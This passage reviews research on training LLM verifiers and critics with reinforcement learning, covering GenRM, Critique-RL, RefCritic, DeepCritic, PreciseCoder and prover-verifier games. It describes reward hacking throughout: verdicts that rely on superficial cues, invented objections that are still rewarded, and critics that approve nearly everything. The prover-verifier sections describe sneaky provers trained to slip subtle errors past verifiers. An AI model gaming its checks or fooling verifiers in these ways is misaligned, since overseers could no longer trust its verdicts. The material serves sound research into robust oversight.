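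In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) trained a reasoning model using PPO, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Its accuracy at judging solutions to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and majority voting over repeated verdicts raised it to about 97.5%. The 2025 problems are a fairer test because Shi and Jin had used the 2024 problems to choose the best version of the model. Majority voting reached about 96.0% on the 2025 problems. Adding more votes fixed none of the remaining mistakes, which Shi and Jin attributed to the model's biases.

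Shi and Jin removed problems that the generator got right in all 16 attempts or in none, because a verifier can earn its reward on these by judging how hard the problem is rather than by checking the solution. When they kept these problems in the training data, accuracy was lower and the gap widened as training went on.

They also combined verdicts with the generator's own consistency. Suppose a generator writes N solutions, the verifier judges each M times, and N_i of the solutions reach answer i. If r_i is the average verdict on that answer, its score is

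r_i − α · ln(NM) / (N_i · M + 1).

The subtracted term penalises answers with little evidence. With N = M = 16 and α = 1, an answer that one solution reached, with an average verdict of 0.95, scores about 0.62. An answer that eight solutions reached, with an average verdict of 0.80, scores about 0.76, so the rule selects it. With this rule, the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME 2025 rose from 54.2% to 70.0% at 16 times the computation, and to 83.3% with more computation.

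Other work trains the verifier alongside the generator. In *Trust, But Verify* (2025), a single model solves problems, then critiques and scores its own solutions, and the answer check provides the reward for both tasks. This joint training is a reinforcement-learning counterpart of GenRM's joint loss, and *FABSVer* (2026) describes it as the usual approach to self-verification.

Higher scores after this training don't always mean better checking. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a crude rule on the Open Proof Corpus (OPC), a collection of about 3,000 proofs with human verdicts. The rule rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts the others only if they contain a dividing line of three hyphens. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.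 The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often used such dividing lines. Rewarding a model for the right verdict can reinforce its use of cues like these as readily as it reinforces checking the mathematics.

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model on this collection, using GRPO and a reward of 1 for each matching verdict. They tested it on 204 other proofs and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Each of the 19 problems had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They calculated precision and recall for approvals, not for reported errors, so the table labels them that way.

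| Judge | Approved proofs that were correct | Correct proofs approved | Approved solutions with the right answer | Right-answer solutions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPC prompt, untrained | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Stricter prompt, untrained | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| OPC prompt, trained | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

Training more than doubled the reliability of approvals on proofs. On the numerical problems, where approving at random would be 50% reliable, reliability rose by only about 2 points, which was within the noise. The model also approved far fewer of these solutions. A stricter prompt had nearly the same effect without training. Some of the model's rejections may have been fair, since a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model mainly became better calibrated and learned to recognise stylistic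 faults, such as missing justifications.

### A right verdict for an invented reason

Among the examples that Zhang and colleagues published is this wrong solution to the problem of simplifying √53:

√53 = √(49 + 4) = √49 + √4 = 7 + 2 = 9.

The error is in the second equality, because the root of a sum is not the sum of the roots. GenRM-CoT instead marked the first equality wrong, on the grounds that the solution "incorrectly breaks down 53 into 49 and 4", although 53 does equal 49 + 4. It marked the later steps wrong only because they followed from the first, and concluded that the answer was incorrect.

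This verifier had learned by imitation, so it received no reward for the critique. Under Mahdavi and colleagues' rule, however, the critique would earn the full reward of 1 because its verdict matches the label. Suppose a model samples eight critiques of this solution. Two identify the false step, three object to the correct equation 53 = 49 + 4, and three approve the answer. Five of the eight earn 1, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO gives the three approvals an advantage of −1.29 and all five rejections +0.77, so the update strengthens the invented objection as much as the real one.

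Inventing faults carries some risk for a verifier, because a model that often objects to true equations will also reject correct solutions and lose the reward each time. *RL Tango* (2025), which trained a verifier on verdicts alone, reports that the verifier's judgments of individual steps gradually became accurate too. But this penalty discourages invented faults only to the extent that the verdict depends on the stated fault. A model can also solve the problem itself, find that its answer differs from the solution's, and then pick a step to blame.

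Another published critique looks like a case of this. The task is to find Jim's age, given that John is 28 and was twice as old as Jim when Digimon launched 20 years ago. John was 8 and Jim was 4 at the launch, so Jim is now 24. The solution defines 2x as John's age at the launch, then wrongly gives his age 20 years ago as 2x − 20, and eventually arrives at 44. GenRM-CoT marked the faulty equations as correct. It rejected only the last line, because 44 differed from its own answer of 24, even though that line follows from the ones before. Someone who trusted the critique would look for the error in the wrong place.

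In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), reviewers examined the reasoning of models that judged debates over an answer. Depending on the debate format, they classed 30–75% of a weak Qwen judge's correct rejections as "lucky", meaning that the judge had not done the work to justify them. Stronger Qwen judges worked out or evaluated the answer in essentially every correct verdict. A verifier's feedback can also contradict its verdict. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example in which an untrained verifier labelled a solution incorrect but ended its feedback with "the final answer is actually correct".

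*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) therefore multiplies the reward for the verdict by a reward for matching the reasons people gave, so a right verdict with bad reasons earns little. DeepSeekMath-V2, covered in a later section, checks whether the reported flaws exist.

### Asking for the step

A judge can also locate an error without explaining it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) show a model a numbered solution and ask which step contains the first error, with "none" as an option. The model assigns a probability to each option in a single pass, without generating text. The model comes from their company, FuturixAI, and consists of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with an added readout that produces the probabilities. The company trained the readout for general decision making, without using reward data or labelled steps.

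They tested the judge on 4,451 answers to competition problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model that failed most of them. The probability of "none" separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.781. The judge's Qwen base model, without the decision training, scored 0.698 when it answered the same question through its ordinary probabilities for the option letters. The comparison therefore measures the value of that training, but it doesn't show that the judge beats a verifier that reasons in writing, because neither model wrote any reasoning.

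The trained judge also chose "none" for 9.6% of the failed solutions, compared with 14.4% for the base model. But when Agnihotri and Kapoor asked it only whether each final answer was correct, in a training run on the same hard problems, it recognised just 65% of the correct ones at a threshold of 0.5.

To see whether the flagged steps were real errors, they took 800 failed solutions and had the small model finish each one several times, starting just before or just after the flagged step. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. For randomly chosen steps, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps tended to make success less likely, though on problems this hard the small model usually failed from either starting point.

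Training the small model with the judge's verdict on the final answer as the reward raised its accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as training with the answer key (76.9%). Random rewards gave 72.8%. These are single training runs, in mathematics only, by the company that makes the judge. When trained only on hard problems, the small model did somewhat worse with the judge than with the answer key, though the difference was within the noise. The step the judge picks shows a generator where to look, but a generator that has misinterpreted the problem may also need an explanation of what is wrong there.

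## Critics rewarded for the repairs their critiques lead to

One way to test whether a critic's explanation helps a generator is to have the generator revise its answer using the explanation. The critic is rewarded if the revised answer is correct. Checking the answer requires an answer key or a set of tests, but nobody has to grade the critique or mark where the error is.

In *RL4F* (2023), Akyürek and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes feedback for repairing another model's outputs. In February 2025, Xie and colleagues applied the idea to competitive programming with CTRL, a method that computes the reward by running the revised program.

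### CTRL: running the revised program

The critic and the generator both start as the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, and only the critic's weights change. The generator writes a program for one of 18,820 problems, the critic samples several critiques of it, and the generator writes a revision for each critique. Xie and colleagues trained the critic with GRPO, giving a critique a reward of 1 if its revision passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. They had also tried PPO, but its value network predicted the rewards too poorly for stable training.

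An untrained critic's critiques rarely lead to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have had little to reward at first. The team therefore began with imitation. The model wrote critiques while it could see the test results, then learned to write the same critiques without them.

On CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, one round of critique and revision gave these results:

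| Critic | Problems solved | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| CTRL | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

Only 7.88% of the programs were correct before any critique. The imitation critic's advice broke about 38% of those correct programs, while CTRL's advice broke about 11%. With CTRL, the generator solved 11.76% of all the problems, the same share as with an untrained critic that could see the test results. After five rounds with CTRL, it solved 16.24%.

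The critic could also help a stronger generator, GPT-4o, though not reliably more than an untrained critic. GPT-4o's score on CodeContests rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round with CTRL. On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent problems, its score rose from 32.32% to 33.39% with CTRL and to 35.36% with the untrained critic.

Reinforcement learning made the critic's advice more useful but did little to improve its verdicts on whether programs were right or wrong. Xie and colleagues scored these verdicts with macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong programs. The untrained critic scored 61.19. Imitation raised the score to 68.55, and reinforcement learning then raised it only to 69.10.

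### Why paying for repairs doesn't teach judgement

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this weakness in *Critique-RL*. They trained critics based on Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, kept the generator fixed, and compared three rewards. Let o be 1 if the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define o′ the same way for the revised answer.

- The refinement reward is o′, the correctness of the revised answer.
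- The change reward is o′ − o, the difference in correctness between the two answers.
- The correction reward is 1 if a wrong answer becomes right, 0.2 if a right answer stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

| Original answer → revised answer | Refinement | Change | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
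| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

None of these rewards depends on the critic's verdict, so a false alarm costs the critic nothing if the generator ignores it.

In the training curves for the refinement and change rewards, the generator made fewer right answers wrong, but its rate of fixing wrong answers hardly improved. Xi and colleagues call these critics overly conservative because they encouraged the generator to keep its answers. The correction reward produced an aggressive critic, with which the generator fixed more wrong answers, but the rate at which it made right answers wrong did not fall much.

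The team also tracked the critics' verdicts on right and wrong answers separately. Under each reward, verdicts on one kind of answer improved while verdicts on the other got worse. Xi and colleagues suggest this happened because the rewards depend on the generator's answers and not on the critic's own judgement.

A rough calculation shows how the rewards could produce these habits of treating every answer alike. Suppose a critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and 100 of 300 answers are wrong, which is close to this generator's error rate on GSM8K. Suppose also that when the critic always urges a change, the generator fixes 20 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 60 of the 200 right ones. Under the refinement or change reward, urging changes gains 20 points and loses 60, so the critic scores higher by approving everything, which leaves the answers unchanged. Under the correction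 reward, each spoiled answer loses only 0.2 points, so urging changes gains 20 points and loses 12, which beats approving everything.

The refinement and change rewards behaved similarly because they differ only by o. The critic can't influence o, since the generator has already written the original answer. For any given answer, a successful revision earns one point more than a failed one under either reward, so on average both push the critic in the same direction.

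### Adding a reward for the verdict

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. Stage I trains the critic on its verdicts alone, as in the verdict-only training described earlier. Stage II adds the repair reward and keeps the verdict reward:

reward = o′ + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) − β₂ × (drift from the Stage I critic).

The drift term discourages the critic from losing the judgement it acquired in Stage I. The main description of the experiments gives β₁ as 0.2, while an appendix gives 0.9 and reports that the results are not sensitive to the choice. With β₁ at 0.2 and the drift term ignored, the critic receives a reward of 1.2 for approving a right answer that stays right. If it calls the same answer wrong, it receives 1.0 when the generator keeps the answer and 0 when the generator replaces it with a wrong one.

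The results on MATH, with a 3-billion-parameter generator and critic, separate the effects of the two rewards:

| Training of the critic | Answers right after revision | Verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Repair reward only (CTRL's method) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Verdict reward only (Stage I) | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage I, then repair reward only | 47.3% | 77.7% |
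| Both rewards, without Stage I | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages in full | 48.6% | 82.8% |

The verdict reward made the critic much better at judging answers, but the generator did no better than with CTRL's method. Using both rewards from the start scored within a point of the full method, so combining them seems to matter more than the order of training.

Small differences in such results may be due to chance. When the team replaced the refinement reward with the change reward in Stage II, accuracy on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, fell from 56.7% to 53.9%. The two rewards should push the critic in the same direction on average, so the drop of nearly three points probably comes more from variation between runs than from the rewards.

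Larger models showed clearer gains. With 7-billion-parameter models, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.7% without a critic to 81.4% with CTRL's method and 87.7% with the two-stage method. On MATH, the two-stage critic raised the generator's accuracy from 45.7% to 58.4%. Accuracy was 49.8% after training the generator itself with reinforcement learning, and 56.5% after training it to correct its own answers.

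The repair-trained critics did badly on unfamiliar problems. Xi and colleagues had 7-billion-parameter critics review Qwen2.5-72B's answers to TheoremQA, whose questions cover mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. Only 21.4% of the answers were right. Critics trained by CTRL's method judged 21.1% of the answers correctly, and those trained by Retroformer, an earlier method that also rewards repair alone, judged 21.4% correctly. A critic that approved every answer would score 21.4%, so these two very probably approved almost everything. The imitation critic scored 23.0%, which suggests that the critics already tended to approve answers before the repair reward was applied, and that the reward failed to correct this.

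The two-stage critic gave the right verdict 46.6% of the time. That is more than twice the 21.4% it would have scored by accepting every answer, though rejecting every answer would have scored 78.6%. Its critiques raised the generator's accuracy from 21.4% to 23.5%.

The repair-trained critics' verdicts on TheoremQA were about as poor with a different generator, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yet the generator's accuracy rose from 21.6% to about 29% after revision. If the critics approved nearly everything here too, most of that gain must have come from giving the generator a second attempt, but the critics would still be rewarded for it under a repair reward.

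### RefCritic: paying for a repair only after a correct objection

A few months before *Critique-RL*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, had combined the two rewards in a different way. Their critic gets 1 point for a right verdict. If the original answer is wrong and the critic says so, the generator also writes eight revisions, and the critic gets a bonus:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0) + λ × s,

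where s is the share of the eight revisions that are right. In every other case the bonus is zero. A critic that objects to a right answer therefore earns nothing, even if the generator ignores the objection.

The bonus tilts the critic towards objecting, because when λ is 1 a correct objection can earn up to 2 points, while a correct approval earns 1. Let p be the probability the critic gives to an answer being wrong, and s the average share of revisions that succeed. Objecting then earns p(1 + s) on average and approving earns 1 − p, so objecting earns more whenever p is above 1/(2 + s). If half of the revisions succeed, that threshold is 0.4, and the critic earns more by rejecting some answers that it thinks are probably right.

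Tang and colleagues trained on one right and one wrong answer per problem where possible, to keep the data balanced. Because the revisions are expensive to generate, they ran 600 steps with λ at 0, which rewards only the verdict, and then 300 steps with λ at 1. For a critic and generator based on Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy after one revision was:

| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
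|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4% | 13.7% | 45.8% |
| Imitation | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, trained further | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Verdict reward, then repair bonus | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The last two rows are the fair comparison, and between them the repair bonus added 1.3 to 2.1 points. The verdict reward accounted for most of the improvement. For a critic based on a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, adding the bonus raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 55.1% to 56.3% but slightly lowered the other two results. The bonus may help less when the model already reasons at length.

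The imitation critic shows that a high verdict score can mean little. On AIME 2025, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, but its critiques raised the generator's accuracy by only 0.6 points. Just 14.4% of the answers were correct, so a critic that rejected every answer would have been right about 86% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that the imitation critics often reached correct verdicts through flawed reasoning and gave vague advice or restated the problem.

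### DeepCritic: naming the first wrong step

In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to check a solution step by step and identify the first wrong step, or answer −1 if there is none. This training requires a label for the first wrong step. They took labels from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked each step, and also tried an automatic labeling method that needs only the final answers.

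The automatic method cuts a wrong solution off after each step and has Qwen2.5-7B finish it several times from there. A step counts as the first wrong one if it meets two conditions:

- Every continuation from that step, and from each later step, reaches a wrong answer.
- From each earlier step, more than half of the continuations reach the right answer.

If no step meets both conditions, the team discards the solution. Suppose the model finishes a four-step solution eight times from each step and succeeds 7, 6, 0 and 0 times. The label is then step 3. If it succeeded 7, 3, 0 and 0 times, there would be no label, because the model sometimes succeeds from step 2 but not reliably. The rule finds the step after which one particular model can't recover. That step is usually an error, but it could also be a valid step that leads to mathematics too hard for the model.

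Before reinforcement learning, the team trained the critic to imitate about 4,500 long critiques by Qwen2.5-72B. The larger model judged each step of a solution and then reviewed its own judgement, and the team kept only the solutions where every second judgement matched the label. Even in this selected set, the model had at first passed 565 of 4,100 wrong steps (14%) and rejected 738 of 23,706 right ones (3%).

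Tang and colleagues tested their own critics and DeepCritic on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution. Tang's critics were trained on whole solutions and did not output step numbers, so a separate model read each critique and extracted the number.

| Critic | Average ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 49.7 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 61.9 |
| DeepCritic, 7 billion parameters | 65.6 |
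| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion, untrained | 67.5 |
| RefCritic on Qwen2.5-14B | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion, untrained | 68.8 |
| RefCritic on the distilled 14-billion model | 77.1 |

RefCritic's critics located errors well without labelled steps, so the labels are not essential. The comparison with DeepCritic doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, though, because DeepCritic has half as many parameters as the RefCritic models. Even so, it scored slightly higher than the Qwen-based one on two of the four parts of the benchmark. Yang and colleagues reported that DeepCritic outperformed distilled DeepSeek-R1 models of the same size, but in Tang and colleagues' test it scored about 2 points lower than one such model.

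### What happens to code that was already correct

A repair reward depends only on the final program, not on which changes produced it. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects needless edits. They trained models to debug programs without a separate critic, so the results apply to critics only by analogy. But they used the same reward as CTRL, which is based on whether the revised program passes the tests.

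Researchers trained models on 5,274 programs, each with a single-line bug. Before and after training, they asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bug. A 4-billion-parameter model left 30.6% of these correct programs untouched before training and 19.3% after GRPO with unit tests as the only reward. The rate also fell in larger models, from 36.6% to 30.7% at 9 billion parameters and from 31.1% to 26.9% at 27 billion.

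Most of the extra edits were needless rather than harmful, though a reviewer would still have to read every change. The 4-billion-parameter model edited more correct programs, but the share of correct programs it broke fell from 19.3% to 17.8%.

PreciseCoder adds a second reward, based on how much of the edit was necessary. Each training program comes with a reference repair. For each known bug, the method takes the reference repair, swaps in the model's own edit for that bug, and runs the tests. If they pass, the model gets credit for fixing the bug. Two quantities follow, which here describe edits rather than reported errors:

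- Edit recall is the share of the bugs that the model fixed.
- Edit precision is the share of its edited lines that the fixes needed, with a small allowance for fixes longer than the reference.

Their harmonic mean is F1, and the combined reward is

reward = ⅔ × (1 if the program passes the tests, otherwise 0) + ⅓ × F1.

A program that passes counts as having full recall. If a model fixes a one-line bug by rewriting four lines, the repair has a precision of 0.25, an F1 of 0.4 and a reward of 0.8. Changing only the faulty line gives a reward of 1. In training, the method standardises the two parts separately before combining them, so any passing repair scores higher than any failing one for the same program.

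Previous methods had simply penalised long edits. Zhan and colleagues found that the length of an edit says little about whether the program passes, with a correlation of about 0.13 between shorter edits and passing. F1 was related to both, so rewarding it did not force the model to trade correctness for brevity. The results for the 4-billion model were:

| Training | Buggy programs fixed | Lines edited per buggy program | Correct programs left untouched | Correct programs broken |
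|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Unit tests only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Unit tests, with correct programs added | 50.6% | 3.8 | 73.7% | 7.9% |

PreciseCoder's training data contained no correct programs, and its training did not reward leaving a program unchanged. It learned to leave correct programs alone by learning to make precise edits to buggy ones. Across the models in the study, edit precision on buggy programs and the rate of leaving correct programs unchanged had a correlation of 0.87.

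The link also worked in the other direction. For the last row of the table, the team added 1,055 correct programs to the unit-test training and rewarded the model for returning them unchanged. Edit precision on buggy programs rose from 30.0% to 53.9%, although the reward for those programs still ignored the size of the edit. However, the model fixed fewer buggy programs. Leaving correct programs unchanged and making precise edits both require a model to decide whether a particular line is wrong, which may be why practice at one improves the other.

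The results also depended on the prompt. The main test told the models that the code contained bugs, even when it didn't. When Zhan and colleagues instead asked the models to check for a bug first and return the code unchanged if there was none, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model left 68.3% of correct programs untouched, compared with 51.4% for the model trained on unit tests alone and 71.9% for PreciseCoder. The unit-test reward therefore still made the model change correct programs more often under a fair prompt, while PreciseCoder's lead over the untrained model shrank from 17 points to less than 4.

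On correct programs, the 9-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model proposed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 4.7 for the untrained model. It left 21% of programs unchanged in the quarter of cases where it proposed the fewest bugs, and 68% in the quarter where it proposed the most. Zhan and colleagues conclude that it kept testing possible bugs and returned the code unchanged when it accepted none of them. But the model used its entire reasoning allowance of 16,384 tokens on 99% of the correct programs, often repeating itself. In the few cases where it stopped sooner, it left only 14% unchanged. It may therefore have left some programs unchanged because it ran out of tokens before settling on a bug to fix.

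## Training critics against a model that is paid to fool them

A repair reward trains a critic on the mistakes a generator happens to make. Programmers can plant harder ones, as they did for CriticGPT, but they have to keep inventing new bugs as the critic improves. A model can plant the errors instead. If it is rewarded for getting them past the critic, the errors should become harder to find as the critic improves, and each one the critic misses can be used to train it further.

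### Prover-verifier games

OpenAI published an early version of this game, though its main aim was to make solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

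The team then trained two GPT-4-family models of different sizes against each other. The smaller one, the verifier, gives each solution a score but writes no critique. In the main experiment, it was pre-trained with a thousandth of the larger model's compute. The larger model is the prover, and its prompt assigns it one of two roles. In both roles it should write solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions should be correct and the sneaky prover's should be wrong.

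Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier trains on correct and wrong solutions to the same problems and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. An answer key supplies the labels.
2. The prover trains with PPO against this verifier, in both roles.
3. The prover's new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round. Both models then restart from their original weights, so only the data changes from round to round.

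The prover's reward depends on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score in the batch. A solution with V′ above zero earns V′ if its correctness matches the prover's role, and −V′ if it doesn't. Any other solution earns −1. Four solutions with invented scores would earn these rewards:

| Solution | V′ | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 |
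| Wrong and convincing | +0.8 | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

In this example, the helpful prover loses more for a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier than for a wrong one that does. Kirchner and colleagues prioritized convincingness because the more obvious rule worked worse. That rule gave a solution its score if its correctness matched the prover's role and a fixed penalty of −2 if it didn't.

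They suspected that the stricter rule led the two provers to write in different styles. A very small classifier could easily tell their solutions apart throughout training under that rule. Since most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones were wrong, a verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the classifier could tell the provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last. CriticGPT's developers had worried about the same shortcut when they tested whether a classifier could detect their contractors' edits.

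Ideally, the game's result would be both complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the game has both properties at an equilibrium where the verifier commits to a strategy first, the provers respond as well as they can, and no player gains by changing strategy. This result holds only if provers can be arbitrary functions. Real language models don't satisfy that assumption, and training may not reach the equilibrium, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

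### Harder to fool, at a cost in accuracy

The researchers tested each round's verifier by training new sneaky provers against it and counting the steps until one could reliably fool it. This took longer in later rounds. After the first round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood every attack for the full 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last of the five rounds. A longer or more inventive attack might still have succeeded against either.

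The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. Early ones included obvious arithmetic errors and irrelevant text. A solution from a later round calculates how much two people each pay to paint 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounds up to four gallons instead of three. The remaining steps follow correctly from that error, so each person's share comes out as $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated the validity of short portions of the solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution was still very low.

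Contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements, and none spent more than four hours on the task. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's, and many more of them were correct. But the helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained on correct answers alone. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggested that a second model could avoid some of it by rewriting an accurate but unreadable solution for human readers.

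The evidence that people found later sneaky solutions harder to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot study in which ten contractors saw the rounds in order over a month. Their accuracy fell, but tiredness or practice could have affected it, and the researchers describe the study as potentially flawed.

The game's success also depended on the size gap between the two models. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the prover wrote gibberish. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. The researchers suspected that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, though they hadn't tuned the training for every size.

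The verifier outputs only a score, which doesn't show a reader that the mistake is in the division. Kirchner and colleagues suggested using the sneaky prover to plant errors for training models to write critiques. Another group did something close to this the following year.

### Self-Play Critic: altering a single step

*SPC* (Self-Play Critic; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the game from whole solutions to single steps. It trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B against each other. One copy, the sneaky generator, is given a math problem, the beginning of a solution and a correct next step, and rewrites that step to contain an error. The other, the critic, is given the problem, the solution so far and a step that may have been altered, and writes a short critique that ends in a verdict.

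Both models first learned by imitation from PRM800K, the dataset of human-labelled steps that DeepCritic also used. PRM800K contains many pairs of right and wrong steps that follow the same partial solution. GPT-4 wrote out how to turn the right step into the wrong one, starting from one of five types of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, misread conditions, a misapplied rule or the wrong approach. The sneaky generator learned from 13,000 of these examples. The critic learned from about 21,800 critiques whose verdicts matched the human labels. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote these critiques, and GPT-4o shortened them.

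When the generator alters a step, it might only reword it or introduce a slip that doesn't affect the answer. To check for this without human help, Chen and colleagues have the solver, the model that wrote the original solution, finish the problem several times from each version of the step. The alteration counts as an error only if the solver reaches the right answer at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

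This strict test measures an error's consequences rather than the error itself. If the solver corrects a real mistake even once, the alteration doesn't count. Like DeepCritic's automatic labels, the test can also label a valid step as an error if the solver always fails after it.

### One round of the game

Suppose the problem is to find the original price of a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The solver's next step is "$80 is 80% of the original price, so the original price is 80 ÷ 0.8", which leads to $100. The sneaky generator rewrites the step as "The discount was 20% of $80, so the original price is 80 + 16."

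The solver then finishes the problem eight times from each version. It reaches $100 seven times from the original step and never from the altered one, so the alteration passes the test. If it had reached $100 even once from the altered step, the generator would have received −1 and the critic would not have been given the step.

The critic now writes four critiques of the altered step. Three object that the discount applies to the original price, not to the $80. One approves the step because 20% of 80 is 16. Each objection gives the critic a reward of +1 and the generator −1, and the approval reverses these rewards. All four critiques respond to the same text, so comparing an objection with the approval isolates the difference between catching the error and missing it. After one round, the critic scored 76.8% on ProcessBench with such pairs and 75.0% without them.

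The critic also judges unaltered steps from correct solutions and gets −1 if it objects to one. A false alarm is therefore penalized as much as a missed error, so the critic can't succeed by always objecting or always approving. But as with other verdict rewards, the critic also gets +1 if it rejects the altered step for an invented reason.

Training uses a fixed set of finished games, in which half of the critic's verdicts are right and half are wrong. The critic's average reward is therefore zero, and right and wrong verdicts get advantages of +1 and −1, apart from a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A third of the generator's examples are wins, and the rest are either alterations that failed the solver test or real errors that the critic caught. The generator's average reward is −⅓, so a win gets an advantage of about +1.33 and either kind of failure gets about −0.67.

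Before training, 21.5% of the generator's alterations passed the solver test. That share fell to 12.1% when the team trained the generator without penalising failed alterations, but rose to 33.6% over two rounds with the penalty. Over those two rounds, the share of valid errors that got past the original critic also rose, from 20.6% to 30.3%. As a result, valid errors that fooled the critic rose from about 4% of all alterations to about 10%.

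### Results, and a second round that made the critic worse

The team tested the critic on single steps, half of them right and half wrong. The ProcessBench score is the average of the critic's recall on correct steps (the share it approves) and on wrong steps (the share it rejects). Guessing would score 50%. These scores are not comparable with the ProcessBench scores reported earlier, because those critics had to find the first wrong step in a whole solution.

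| Model | Average recall over correct and wrong steps |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters, untrained | 75.2% |
| SPC after imitation only | 70.8% |
| SPC after one round of the game | 76.8% |
| SPC after two rounds | 77.7% |

The wrong steps in ProcessBench are natural errors from twelve models. The first round therefore shows that practising on errors planted by a model can improve a critic's judgement of natural ones. It added 6 points for a critic already trained on human-labelled steps.

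The first attempt at a second round lowered the critic's score from 76.8% to 72.0%. The researchers had the improved generator play the improved critic and trained on these games together with those from round one. The generator had won only 13.2% of the new games, and the researchers thought the critic might have overfitted.

A weak opponent provides fewer useful examples. If each of the critic's four critiques had an independent 13.2% chance of missing the error, some would catch it and others would miss it for about 43% of the altered steps. With a 32.5% chance, the share would be about 78%. Real critiques of the same step are likely to succeed or fail together, so the actual shares would be lower. The few errors that still fool a strong critic may also be unusual, and training on them repeatedly could distort its judgement of ordinary steps.

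Chen and colleagues fixed this by matching the improved generator with the original critic, against which the generator won 32.5% of its games. They added these games to the first round's data and retrained the original critic on both, starting from its state after imitation. This produced the two-round critic that scored 77.7%. They compare the approach to learning chess against players of similar strength.

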